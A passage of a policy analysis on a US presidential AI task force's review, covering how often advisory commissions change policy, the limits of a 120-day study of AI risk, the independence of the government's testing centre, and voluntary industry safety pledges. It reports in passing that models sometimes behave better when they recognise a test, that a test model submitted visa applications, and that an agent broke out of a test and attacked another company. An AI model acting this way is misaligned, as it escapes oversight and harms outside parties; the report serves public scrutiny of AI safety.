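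NTIA did not put numbers on the risk. It wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" and that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It instead recommended preparing policy actions for different risk scenarios. This recommendation is the closest any of these federal reports comes to setting thresholds, but other officials would have had to set the levels.

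The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI* reported that the task force found limited evidence for restricting open models and urged Congress to focus on "real, demonstrable harms". Requiring evidence of harm before acting protects developers from rules based on speculation. This approach works well for fraud or discrimination, where early cases are small and investigators can count them, but badly for an engineered pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be the pandemic itself.

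The White House's Action Plan acknowledges that frontier models "may pose novel national security risks" involving cyberattacks and weapons, and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It calls for testing and research in response. The plan does not estimate how likely or severe these risks are, or set any test result that would delay a model's release.

SCSP's group went further on this point than the government. One of its ten findings is that officials should set measurable labour-market thresholds in advance and expand support for workers when the economy reaches them. For example, Congress could decide now to increase retraining funds if unemployment among recent graduates stays above a chosen level for six months. People who disagree about whether AI will destroy jobs could all vote for that, since it would cost little if few jobs are lost.

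The same approach would be harder to use for dangerous models. The government publishes unemployment figures every month, but no official series measures how much a model helps someone make a weapon, and companies hold many of the test results. CAISI's evaluations could supply some of the measurements. But the Wilson Center found that the public record does not yet show how agencies use those evaluations when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

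## From recommendation to action

Published success rates for advisory reports range from about a tenth to more than two-thirds. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

Adoption often doesn't lead to implementation, because an official can accept a recommendation and never find the money for it. A third measure is influence, which is whether the report caused the action. If an agency carries out a recommendation it had already decided on, the recommendation counts as implemented, but the report had no influence.

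Suppose a task force makes 20 recommendations about AI, and someone checks two years later what became of them.

| Invented recommendations | Number | Accepted | Carried out | Carried out because of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate current policy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| New, accepted, no money | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| New, accepted, carried out | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rejected or ignored | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
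| Total | 20 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Rate | | 75% | 45% | 15% |

In the third row, an agency had planned one of the four actions before the task force met. The government could truthfully announce that it had accepted 75% of the advice, although the report changed the outcome in only 15% of cases. Leaving out the five restatements lowers the implementation rate to 27%, or four of the other 15 recommendations. Someone who scored whole reports instead of single recommendations would record a success, because agencies acted on at least one important item.

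Influence is the most useful of the three for judging whether advice reduces a risk, but the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the advice.

### Research on commissions

In 1975, Thomas Wolanin published the first systematic study of what governments did with commissions' advice. He covered 99 presidential commissions, from Harry Truman's presidency through Richard Nixon's first term (1945 to 1973). Hagenstein (1977) reports in *Commissions and Public Land Policies* that Wolanin found presidents publicly backed or acted on major recommendations from 68% of the commissions, and that new laws or administrative action put major recommendations from 58% into effect.

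Later writers report his results differently. Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), says the government acted on an important recommendation from "roughly half" of the 99. Moore (1985), in *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission*, says over two-thirds had at least one principal recommendation adopted. Moore's figure looks like the 68% for presidential support, described as adoption, so even people citing the same book can substitute one measure for another.

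All of these figures count commissions, and a commission with a hundred recommendations needs only one important success to be counted. Counting recommendations gives a much lower success rate. In *9/11*, Zegart (2007) traced 340 proposals for reforming American intelligence agencies, from a dozen unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001. She found that 268 (79%) led to no action. Agencies fully implemented 35 (about 10%), and most of those were calls for more study. She thought the advice was good, because 84% of the proposals concerned four weaknesses, such as poor information sharing, that investigators later found had left the country exposed to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

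Jordan Tama, a political scientist, is more optimistic. His book covers all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He included only temporary, purely advisory panels with at least one private citizen. Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) describe his two measures of impact in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews with a reply by Tama. He checked whether the government had adopted a panel's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. In 209 interviews, he also asked commission participants and officials to rate each panel's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

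The statistical tests in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* supported three predictions about which panels influence policy:

- **Crisis.** Panels formed after a disaster or scandal do better, because the event has made the status quo unpopular.
- **Who appoints.** Panels created by the executive branch do better than those created by Congress, which takes longer to choose members and tends to choose more partisan ones.
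- **Scope.** Panels with a narrow mandate find it easier to agree on their recommendations and to argue for them afterwards.

These are only tendencies. The 9/11 Commission ranked highest even though Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate, and it was helped by a unanimous report and a long public campaign.

The ratings are also less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, points out that some panels' scores rest on only two interviews, and the median panel's on six. A terrorism commission led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its principal recommendations in the following year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson credits it with many quiet improvements inside the agencies. He worked for that commission, so he has a reason to think it underrated, but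 two interviews are still too few to support a score.

In his reply, Tama gives two reasons why his results differ from Zegart's. She required implementation, while he required only adoption, on the grounds that a commission has usually disbanded before anyone carries out its advice. She also studied a decade without a major intelligence crisis. Both explanations are plausible. The difference between scoring panels and scoring proposals probably matters too, since a panel can get its main idea adopted even when most of its other proposals are not.

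Erik Dahl, another reviewer, notes that Tama's definition of success is rather easy to meet. A panel that studied the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in Africa counts as a success because funding for embassy security rose, but the panel did not change how the country saw the threat from terrorism before the 2001 attacks.

The Super Intelligence Force meets only some of Tama's criteria. The president appointed it after a summer of publicized AI incidents, but its mandate is very broad. It also has little of the credibility of a bipartisan group independent of the government, which Tama considers the main source of a commission's power. Because its members all work for Trump, Congress could learn little from a unanimous report about whether Democrats could accept it.

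### Whether commissions are a way to delay

Many people in Washington assume that a president who appoints a commission wants to avoid acting. When John McCain proposed one on the financial crisis in 2008, Barack Obama called the idea "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". Some scholars mostly agree. Tama quotes Mark Fenster, who describes the usual influence of commissions as "from marginal to nil", and cites Kenneth Kitts, who studied five national security panels and describes them as tools for damage control.

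Presidents do sometimes appoint commissions to avoid a difficult issue. Hagenstein reproduces the journalist Elizabeth Drew's 1968 list of eight reasons for appointing one, which includes postponing action while claiming to be at work on the problem, and drawing political pressure away from the White House. The reasons that *Terrorism and National Security Reform* collects from Zegart, Wolanin and other scholars also include getting new ideas, building consensus and working around a gridlocked Congress or obstructive agencies. Wolanin ranked avoiding or managing a difficult issue as the least common of five purposes, and analysing policy as the most common. He may have undercounted avoidance, because presidents rarely admit to it.

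*Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) found no significant difference, across four survey experiments, in public approval between a president who acted directly and one who handed the issue to a commission. This supports the sceptics, since a president can look busy instead of acting and lose little approval for it. The experiments also count somewhat against Tama's explanation, because respondents did not expect policies that came through a commission to work any better. Commissions may still be credible to members of Congress, whom the experiments did not test.

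Even a commission that a president appoints to escape pressure can change policy. In February 2004, after inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President George W. Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission to examine the intelligence agencies. Tama concludes that Bush mainly wanted to defuse the issue before his re-election campaign. The commission made 74 proposals in March 2005, and a New York Times editorial said the commission could have saved time and paper by not publishing them.

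Bush then ordered agency heads to tell his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, how they planned to implement each proposal. She met with them often over the following months and pressed them on proposals they resisted. Within a year the FBI had combined its intelligence and counterterrorism work in a single branch, over its director's objections, and the Justice Department had a new national security division. Officials told Tama that the White House had not considered changes on this scale before the report. A senior FBI official, whose bureau had opposed the reorganization, agreed that it happened because of the commission. His account is unusually good evidence of the commission's influence, since he had no obvious reason to flatter it.

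More broadly, Tama found that commissions formed to deflect pressure tend to produce more reform than those formed to promote a policy. The sceptics are closer to the truth about reviews that no crisis prompted and about most individual recommendations.

Publicity does not guarantee influence either. President Lyndon Johnson's commission on the riots of 1967 sold more than two million copies of its report, but Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, finds that no significant change in policy followed. Almost nobody noticed the Hart-Rudman Commission's January 2001 warning that terrorists were likely to attack the United States at home, and anyone assessing its influence that August would have found almost none. After the September attacks, however, Senator Joseph Lieberman based a bill on the commission's main proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security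 in November 2002.

### Following up a report

Bush's use of Townsend suggests that what happens after publication matters a great deal. In 1975, GAO's *Better Followup System Needed To Deal With Recommendations By Study Commissions* examined what the government had done with five large reports and found effective follow-up for only one.

The Public Land Law Review Commission spent more than four years producing 137 recommendations but didn't clearly say who should act on each. It had powerful allies in Congress, where 13 of its 19 members, including the chairman, served. The Agriculture Department sent the White House an analysis of the report within six weeks of publication and got no response. Five years later, nobody in the executive branch was responsible for deciding how to respond to the report as a whole.

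The government formally answered the National Commission on Materials Policy, which had made 177 detailed recommendations. Some of its answers were "concurrence in principle", a phrase that can hide a refusal to act. For example, when the commission called for early completion of surveys of the nation's major underground water reserves, the government concurred in principle, said that two departments were working towards this, and added that "Increased activity will be required". A tally of adopted recommendations would include this one, even though the answer gave no date, no amount of money and no one to ask later.

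GAO's one good example was the Commission on Government Procurement, which made 149 recommendations in December 1972 and marked 63 as needing legislation. The White House budget office assigned each recommendation to one of 14 lead agencies, which worked through 74 task groups. Each group had to propose accepting, modifying or rejecting the recommendation, and then draft the rule or bill to carry it out. Two congressional subcommittees followed the work, and GAO published regular progress reports. By 1975 the government expected to accept most of the recommendations and reject perhaps 10 to 15%, and Congress had created a new office for procurement policy.

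GAO was praising a system it helped to run, and its head had sat on the procurement commission, so it was not a neutral judge. Purchasing rules are also easier to agree on than land or water rights. But the assignments make a rejection visible, which is an advantage on any subject. The budget office agreed that the government should pay more attention to commission reports but opposed GAO's proposal for a law requiring formal follow-up.

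### Three reviews of AI policy

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By Tama's criteria it should have struggled, because it came from Congress, had a broad mandate and followed no disaster. It compensated by making its advice easy to use. Congressional leaders had chosen 12 of its 15 members, and it sent Congress recommendations in instalments, so legislators could add them to the defence policy act, which passes almost every year. Its final report, in March 2021, included draft bill text.

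Congress enacted some of the commission's proposals and weakened or ignored others. The defence act passed in January 2021 set up a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource, which the commission had recommended the year before. Five years later, the bill to establish the resource permanently had still not passed. The commission wanted a 40% tax credit for building chip factories, and in 2022 Congress passed a 25% credit along with large subsidies. It did not create the Digital Service Academy that the commission proposed for training government technologists. The percentage of proposals enacted would depend on how partial adoptions, such as the smaller tax credit, are counted.

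It is harder to judge the commission's influence than to establish which of its recommendations were adopted. Academics at Stanford were also campaigning for a national research computing resource. Before the final report came out, chip companies had lobbied for subsidies and legislators had introduced a bill to provide them. The commission's draft text probably affected the details and timing of some provisions more than whether Congress acted.

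California's review looked like deflection at first, because Governor Gavin Newsom announced it in September 2024 on the same day he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He said Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help the state develop a better approach. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report that June. The report recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents and independent checks on safety claims, but did not endorse a bill.

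Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July he expanded it to include transparency and incident reporting, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers. Companies that break its disclosure and reporting rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits, so the group's advice on independent checks had much less effect than its advice on disclosure.

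The British government adopted its review's advice fastest. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan at ministers' request. The government published it on 13 January 2025 and said the same day that it would take forward all 50 recommendations. A government can respond that quickly only if officials have negotiated over the text beforehand, so the acceptance rate is very weak evidence of how much the plan changed policy.

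The plan had uneven results. It called for a twentyfold increase in public AI computing capacity by 2030. The Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in Bristol in July 2025, added to that capacity, but the previous government had funded it in 2023. The plan also recommended changing copyright law to make training AI on published work easier. Musicians and authors objected strongly, and Parliament passed a data law in June 2025 without making the change. A supercomputer in Edinburgh is better evidence of the plan's influence. The government shelved the project in August 2024, then committed up to £750 million to it in June 2025.

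### What the successful cases had in common

In most of these cases, someone other than the authors took responsibility for the advice after the report came out. Townsend did so for the Robb-Silberman proposals and Wiener for California's. Hastedt, the third main reviewer of Tama's book, asked whether commissions need such a champion inside government. Tama answered that they do, although sometimes one appears only after the report.

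Legal text helps when the next step is legislation, as with SB 53 and the defence acts, and money helps when the next step is construction, as in Edinburgh. Follow-up dates seem to matter most for changes inside agencies, where delay is easy and few outsiders are watching. For example, the procurement task groups had to answer to an outside auditor, and NASA had 30 days to tell Reagan how it would carry out the Challenger recommendations.

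An owner, a budget and a deadline are not enough without a sponsor who has power over the remaining step. After the 2014 big data review, the Obama administration had a draft privacy bill and the president's support, but Congress had to pass the bill and did not act. Bush, by contrast, could overrule the director of the FBI. The successful cases are also the ones people write about, and some forgotten reports may have had all three.

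The task force therefore has reason to favour recommendations that Trump can carry out himself, each with a named official and a deadline. A proposal for a new law would need at least a draft bill and a member of Congress ready to introduce it.

### When the sponsor already wanted the change

Perhaps powerful sponsors pick the recommendations they already agreed with. In that case, the owner, the money and the legal text would all be signs of an earlier decision, and the report would not have influenced it.

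When presidents proposed measures based on a commission's advice, Congress passed legislation in over 80% of cases, compared with 46% for all their domestic proposals. Moore, who cites these figures in favour of commissions, attributes the difference to the endorsement of a bipartisan group. But presidents choose which recommendations to send to Congress, and they may choose the ones most likely to pass. Moore was also arguing for a new commission on benefit spending, so he had a reason to prefer the explanation that favours commissions.

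The objection is strong for the British plan, where ministers agreed to everything at once, and for recommendations that restate current policy. It fails for the FBI reorganization, which the White House had not considered before the report. It is also weak for Edinburgh, where ministers reversed a recent decision, although a new budget may have influenced them more than Clifford's advice.

A report can also make a difference when its sponsor already wanted the change but could not get it. In 1983 Ronald Reagan was 50 to 100 House votes short of funding the MX nuclear missile, according to Moore. A bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft put together a compromise that included the missile, and enough members then voted for it. Similarly, Wiener had wanted a California law on frontier models since at least early 2024 but lacked the governor's signature. The experts' report gave Newsom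 a basis for signing a bill a year after rejecting one. The new bill was also much milder, and nobody can say whether that or the report mattered more.

Bessent and Wiles already favour some oversight of AI companies, so their support for a recommendation in February would be weak evidence that the report had changed anything. Support from Sacks or Michael for a rule they had previously resisted would be much stronger evidence.

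## How much about AI risk can be learned in 120 days

A recommendation that persuades sceptics can still be wrong, so the quality of the February report is limited by what its writers can learn about AI risk by then. They can collect what people already know, run new tests on AI models, or forecast what later models will do.

| Task | Time | Access | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect what is known | Weeks to six months | Published research, plus whatever companies and intelligence agencies will share | A few specialists and research assistants |
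| Test models afresh | Days with an existing test, months with a new one | The models themselves, including unreleased ones | Test engineers and experts on the harm in question |
| Forecast | Days to weeks | Data on past progress and on companies' plans | Forecasters and subject specialists |

If the task force wants a month to use PCAST's risk study before 12 February, the council has about 13 weeks to write it.

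### What each task needs

Collecting existing evidence fits the deadline best. A full evidence synthesis, a systematic search and summary of the research on a question, normally takes four to six months. *Conducting two evidence syntheses in six weeks* (Ames, Kornør and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which researchers worked intensively to finish much sooner.

The National Academies, a private organization that advises the US government on science, have worked even faster. In March 2020 they set up a committee to answer federal officials' questions about COVID-19. One month after its first meeting, it had produced 11 short reports called rapid expert consultations, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*. That pace was possible because virologists could draw on decades of research. Research on AI risk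 is much younger, and companies hold a lot of it.

Testing takes longer when no suitable test exists. Engineers can run an existing automated test on a new model in days. For a new test, specialists have to write the tasks, decide what counts as success and check the scoring, and then someone has to verify the results. In spring 2026, GAO tested whether four widely used AI platforms would help plan attacks. It dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. At that pace, results from tests begun in mid-October would not reach the public before March, although the task force could see them earlier.

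Testers also need access to the model. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities, while the White House was still negotiating access. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing centre already had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps power companies, hospitals and others defend against cyberattacks, did not.

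Forecasting needs the least time. A small group can extend past trends, or ask specialists separately for probabilities, and finish in a few weeks. (Sending the same questions to ten or more outsiders might require the 90-day clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.) Most of the useful forecasts concern later years, so nobody can check them before February. PCAST can at least make them specific enough to score later. Instead of predicting that "AI will make cyberattacks worse," it could give a 70% chance, to invent an example, that attackers using AI will shut down a regional power grid by the end of 2028.

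### Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure

PCAST has the most material to collect in this area, including two broad assessments published in 2026.

Bliss, England and Vigna (2026) wrote the faster report, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, for the National Academies with private funding. They had help from Academies staff and several outside experts, and the report came out in June.

According to the National Academies, the programme that paid for the authors' work aims to give advice in "weeks to a few months". The authors expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because an attacker needs only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything. They think defenders could gain the advantage in the longer term if governments and companies invest enough. Their instructions ruled out formal findings and recommendations.

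GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) followed on 20 November. GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day expert meeting. It found that AI has increased the reach and speed of familiar attacks, and that attackers have begun using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. It set out 16 policy options without choosing among them, ranging from better sharing of threat information to requiring a person's approval before an AI security tool takes a consequential action.

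GAO's project began in May 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in a database run by EPTA, a network of bodies that advise parliaments on technology. If that is right, the work took about six months. A similar assessment begun on the day the task force adopted its charter would finish in mid-April, two months after the deadline.

GAO's assessment offers policymakers more options, but both groups reported that there was no widely accepted way to evaluate what AI can do in cyberattacks. Bliss and her co-authors wrote this in June, and GAO did in November. Several more months of reading and interviewing could not solve the problem, because someone has to develop the tests. PCAST therefore loses fairly little by collecting information quickly. However, both groups drew on the same fairly small field of experts, so their agreement is weaker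 confirmation than it seems.

Measuring whether attackers or defenders are gaining would take longer than 120 days. It would require comparable data on attempted attacks, successful attacks and how long companies take to fix weaknesses, over a long enough period to tell a trend from a bad month. Experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge. Even if the task force's planned reporting channel had opened on 5 December, it would have collected only ten weeks of reports by 12 February. The number of reports would probably have risen during those weeks simply because more companies had started reporting.

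### Biosecurity and dual use

PCAST can also start from existing work on biology. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose AI models, specialized biological AI tools, biological data and the screening of DNA orders as separate subjects. This is useful because the risks differ. A chatbot might help someone with little training do laboratory work, while a specialized tool might help an expert design something they could not design alone.

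Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, cites a 2025 National Academies report on the benefits and risks of AI in biotechnology. The committee behind that report concluded that the AI tools of the time could not design a new virus from scratch. About six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. Those viruses are harmless to people, and the researchers used a known virus as a template, so the committee's conclusion may still hold for human viruses, but PCAST would have to check that before repeating the conclusion in February.

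The most direct way to find out whether chatbots help novices is to have novices work in a supervised laboratory, some with AI and the others with only the internet, and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes such a trial, which randomized 153 participants. It found no significant difference in how many completed the full set of tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the results came out the following February, when newer models were already in use.

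A trial with the models of late 2026 would need volunteers, a laboratory, safety approval and weeks of bench work. PCAST could recommend one, but it could not have the results in time.

### Model control and accountability

Most of the evidence on whether developers can control their models comes from the developers' own tests and from incidents, such as the Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Incidents prove that a kind of failure is possible, but outsiders cannot tell from them how often it happens because they do not know how many tasks the same models completed without trouble.

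The frequency matters because nobody can yet guarantee a model's behaviour from its design, and testers have to estimate the risk statistically instead. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the June consultation, says in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that even experts often cannot explain precisely why generative AI works.

If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 failure-free tests rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still have up to 1,000 failures among them. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million failure-free tests.

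Computers can often run enough tests in 120 days, but making the tests resemble real use is harder. Models also sometimes identify a situation as a likely test, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Following agents in ordinary use for many months, with access to the companies' logs, would provide better evidence. In the time available, PCAST could probably investigate a handful of incidents properly.

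Questions of accountability are easier to answer in 120 days. Lawyers can work out within weeks who is liable under current law when an AI agent causes damage, and identify where the law is unclear. They do not need access to unreleased models, and their answer will not change when a company releases a new model.

### How much AI changes during the review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a 27-hour horizon may take far less than 27 hours to finish such a task.

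In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The 120 days of the review are about 3.9 months, so the expected growth is

2^(3.9 / 3.6) ≈ 2.1

and 27 hours would become about 58. In eight-hour working days, that is an increase from about three and a half days to just over seven. If an agency acted on the evidence a year after PCAST collected it, the same trend would give a tenfold increase.

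The trend may not continue, and the exact rate is uncertain. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, which would give 52 hours at the end of the review instead of 58. The one-hour and 27-hour figures are only roughly comparable because METR used harder tasks for the later one, but at either rate the horizon roughly doubles during the review.

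The measure has other limits that matter more for a study of risk. Success half the time is not enough for work that nobody checks, and models are reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which excludes much real work. Doubling the horizon also does not necessarily double the danger, which depends too on who can use a model, how well its safeguards work and how prepared the potential victims are.

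Some findings will go out of date much faster than others. The most fragile are findings that no public model can do something, since a single release can make them false. Findings that a particular model can do something usually last, because other developers tend to catch up even if the first one withdraws its model. Findings about safeguards can change in either direction within days, when a company fixes a weakness or a user discovers a new one. Facts about institutions, such as which agencies can test unreleased models or how long hospitals take to install security updates, change slowly. PCAST should therefore date every finding about capabilities, name the model it concerns, and base its main recommendations on the facts that change slowly where it can.

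Anthropic's Mythos appeared in the spring, while Bliss and her co-authors were writing. She told ASU News that limiting the release of such a model was not enough and that long-term resilience mattered more. That advice would still have applied if another company had released a stronger model the next week. She also wants continuous rapid assessments alongside longer ones, which a task force that ends after 120 days cannot provide.

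### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December, in the middle of the review, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

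A literature review finished in November would have missed this announcement. The National Academies consultation had left out cryptography in June because it might need separate analysis. The announcement also changes what PCAST has to consider. A program's owner can fix a mistake that AI finds in the program, but a weakness in a widely used algorithm affects every program that relies on it, including those without mistakes.

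PCAST cannot assess the discovery from public sources, because the methods are secret. It would need a closed briefing from the companies or from the agencies they informed, and mathematicians with security clearances to evaluate the briefing. PCAST could arrange this before February, but doing so would take time away from the rest of the study.

The government published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024 and was already telling agencies to move to them. PCAST should still recommend that move, but the new evidence gives it a reason to recommend an earlier date and to ask which banks, utilities and agencies are furthest behind.

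### Who supplies the evidence

PCAST depends on companies for information about their unreleased models unless the government can run its own tests. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does most of that testing. An Associated Press investigation, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is roughly $3.3 million over 120 days for all of the centre's work.

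CAISI has also lost two directors. The administration hired and fired the first within days in April, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems.

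Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISI's results to suit the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, but said in a general statement that Trump had established the task force and commissioned the PCAST study, and would ensure continued American leadership.

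None of these accounts shows that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders can't check as long as CAISSI doesn't publish its results. The White House's answer also points to a study that may need CAISSI's evidence, so it does little to settle the question of independence. Kratsios, who co-chairs PCAST with David Sacks, would oversee both the government's testers and the council that weighs their results.

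PCAST's membership raises a similar concern. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all of the first 13 members, named in March, were current or former chief executives of technology companies. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The only university scientist was the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives.

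The order that set up the council calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*. None of the 13 members is known mainly for work on biosecurity. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said in March that it would appoint more.

Executives who serve as reviewers know how their companies build and test models, and can get answers from their staff quickly. But several of them would lose money if the government slowed the release of new models or the construction of data centres.

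The council members' interests also differ. The first 13 members included executives from Meta and Google but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, which compete with both companies. Those executives might be willing to criticize a rival's safety record. OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to be careful about giving unpublished test results to a council that includes their competitors.

PCAST could partly address this before February by naming who supplied each important result and asking CAISI or a university laboratory to repeat the few results its recommendations depend on most.

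## Voluntary pledges and existing powers

If the task force proposes no new law, its recommendations will depend on what AI companies agree to do and what federal agencies can make them do under current law. Companies can quickly agree to almost anything, but they can also stop keeping their pledges. Agencies can force companies to act, though Congress created most of the agencies' powers to deal with other problems, such as false advertising and weapons exports.

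### The White House Accord

Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). From that account and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, its main promises are:

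- "robust internal controls" in areas that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- efforts to ensure that models do not hack into other systems "in unintended ways";
- an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- a committee of each company's board to evaluate what the internal and external auditors report.

Stan (2026) writes in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text. Microsoft's absence matters because the company develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon both signed a White House pledge in 2023, so they probably do not object to pledges in general.

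Stan also relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the Accord and circulated the draft. Companies that write their own promises are likely to choose ones they can easily keep. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signers were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they pledged. The Accord could still raise standards at whichever signer was doing least.

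The Accord has no penalties and no timetable. Press accounts mention no duty to publish the audits, so the public might not learn if an auditor found a problem. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). So far the only oversight seems to be the working group that Clayton and Cairncross run. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

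### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", a phrase with no legal force. American courts generally enforce a promise only if someone gave something in return for it, or reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Neither seems to apply here, so nobody could sue a signer merely for failing to hire an auditor. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish companies that broke the principles, but he also said voluntary codes like this "cannot simply be brushed aside".

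The Accord could matter indirectly in court. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive. The same false statement to investors could break securities law. Someone harmed by a model could cite the Accord as evidence of the precautions a careful developer takes. The board committee may also make directors easier to sue, because shareholders have a stronger case against directors who ignored an unfavorable audit than against directors who never saw one.

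All of these routes work better for the Accord's procedural promises than for its promises about safety. A court can establish whether an auditor exists, but it would struggle to decide whether a company's controls were "robust" because there is no agreed test for robustness.

The signers left open the possibility of turning their promises into law, but that does not look close. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in the House task force's 2024 report.

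### How well companies kept earlier pledges

The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from the pledge that the Biden White House negotiated in 2023. It contained eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognize AI-generated content. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. All of the Accord's six signers except xAI also signed this pledge.

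Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

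Being open about safety practices has some value, but it is a poor measure of whether they work. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and the scoring could not count what they kept private. The scores could also be too generous, because a company can describe a safety practice that its engineers do not follow. OpenAI had the highest score, and less than a year later one of its agents broke out of a test and attacked another company.

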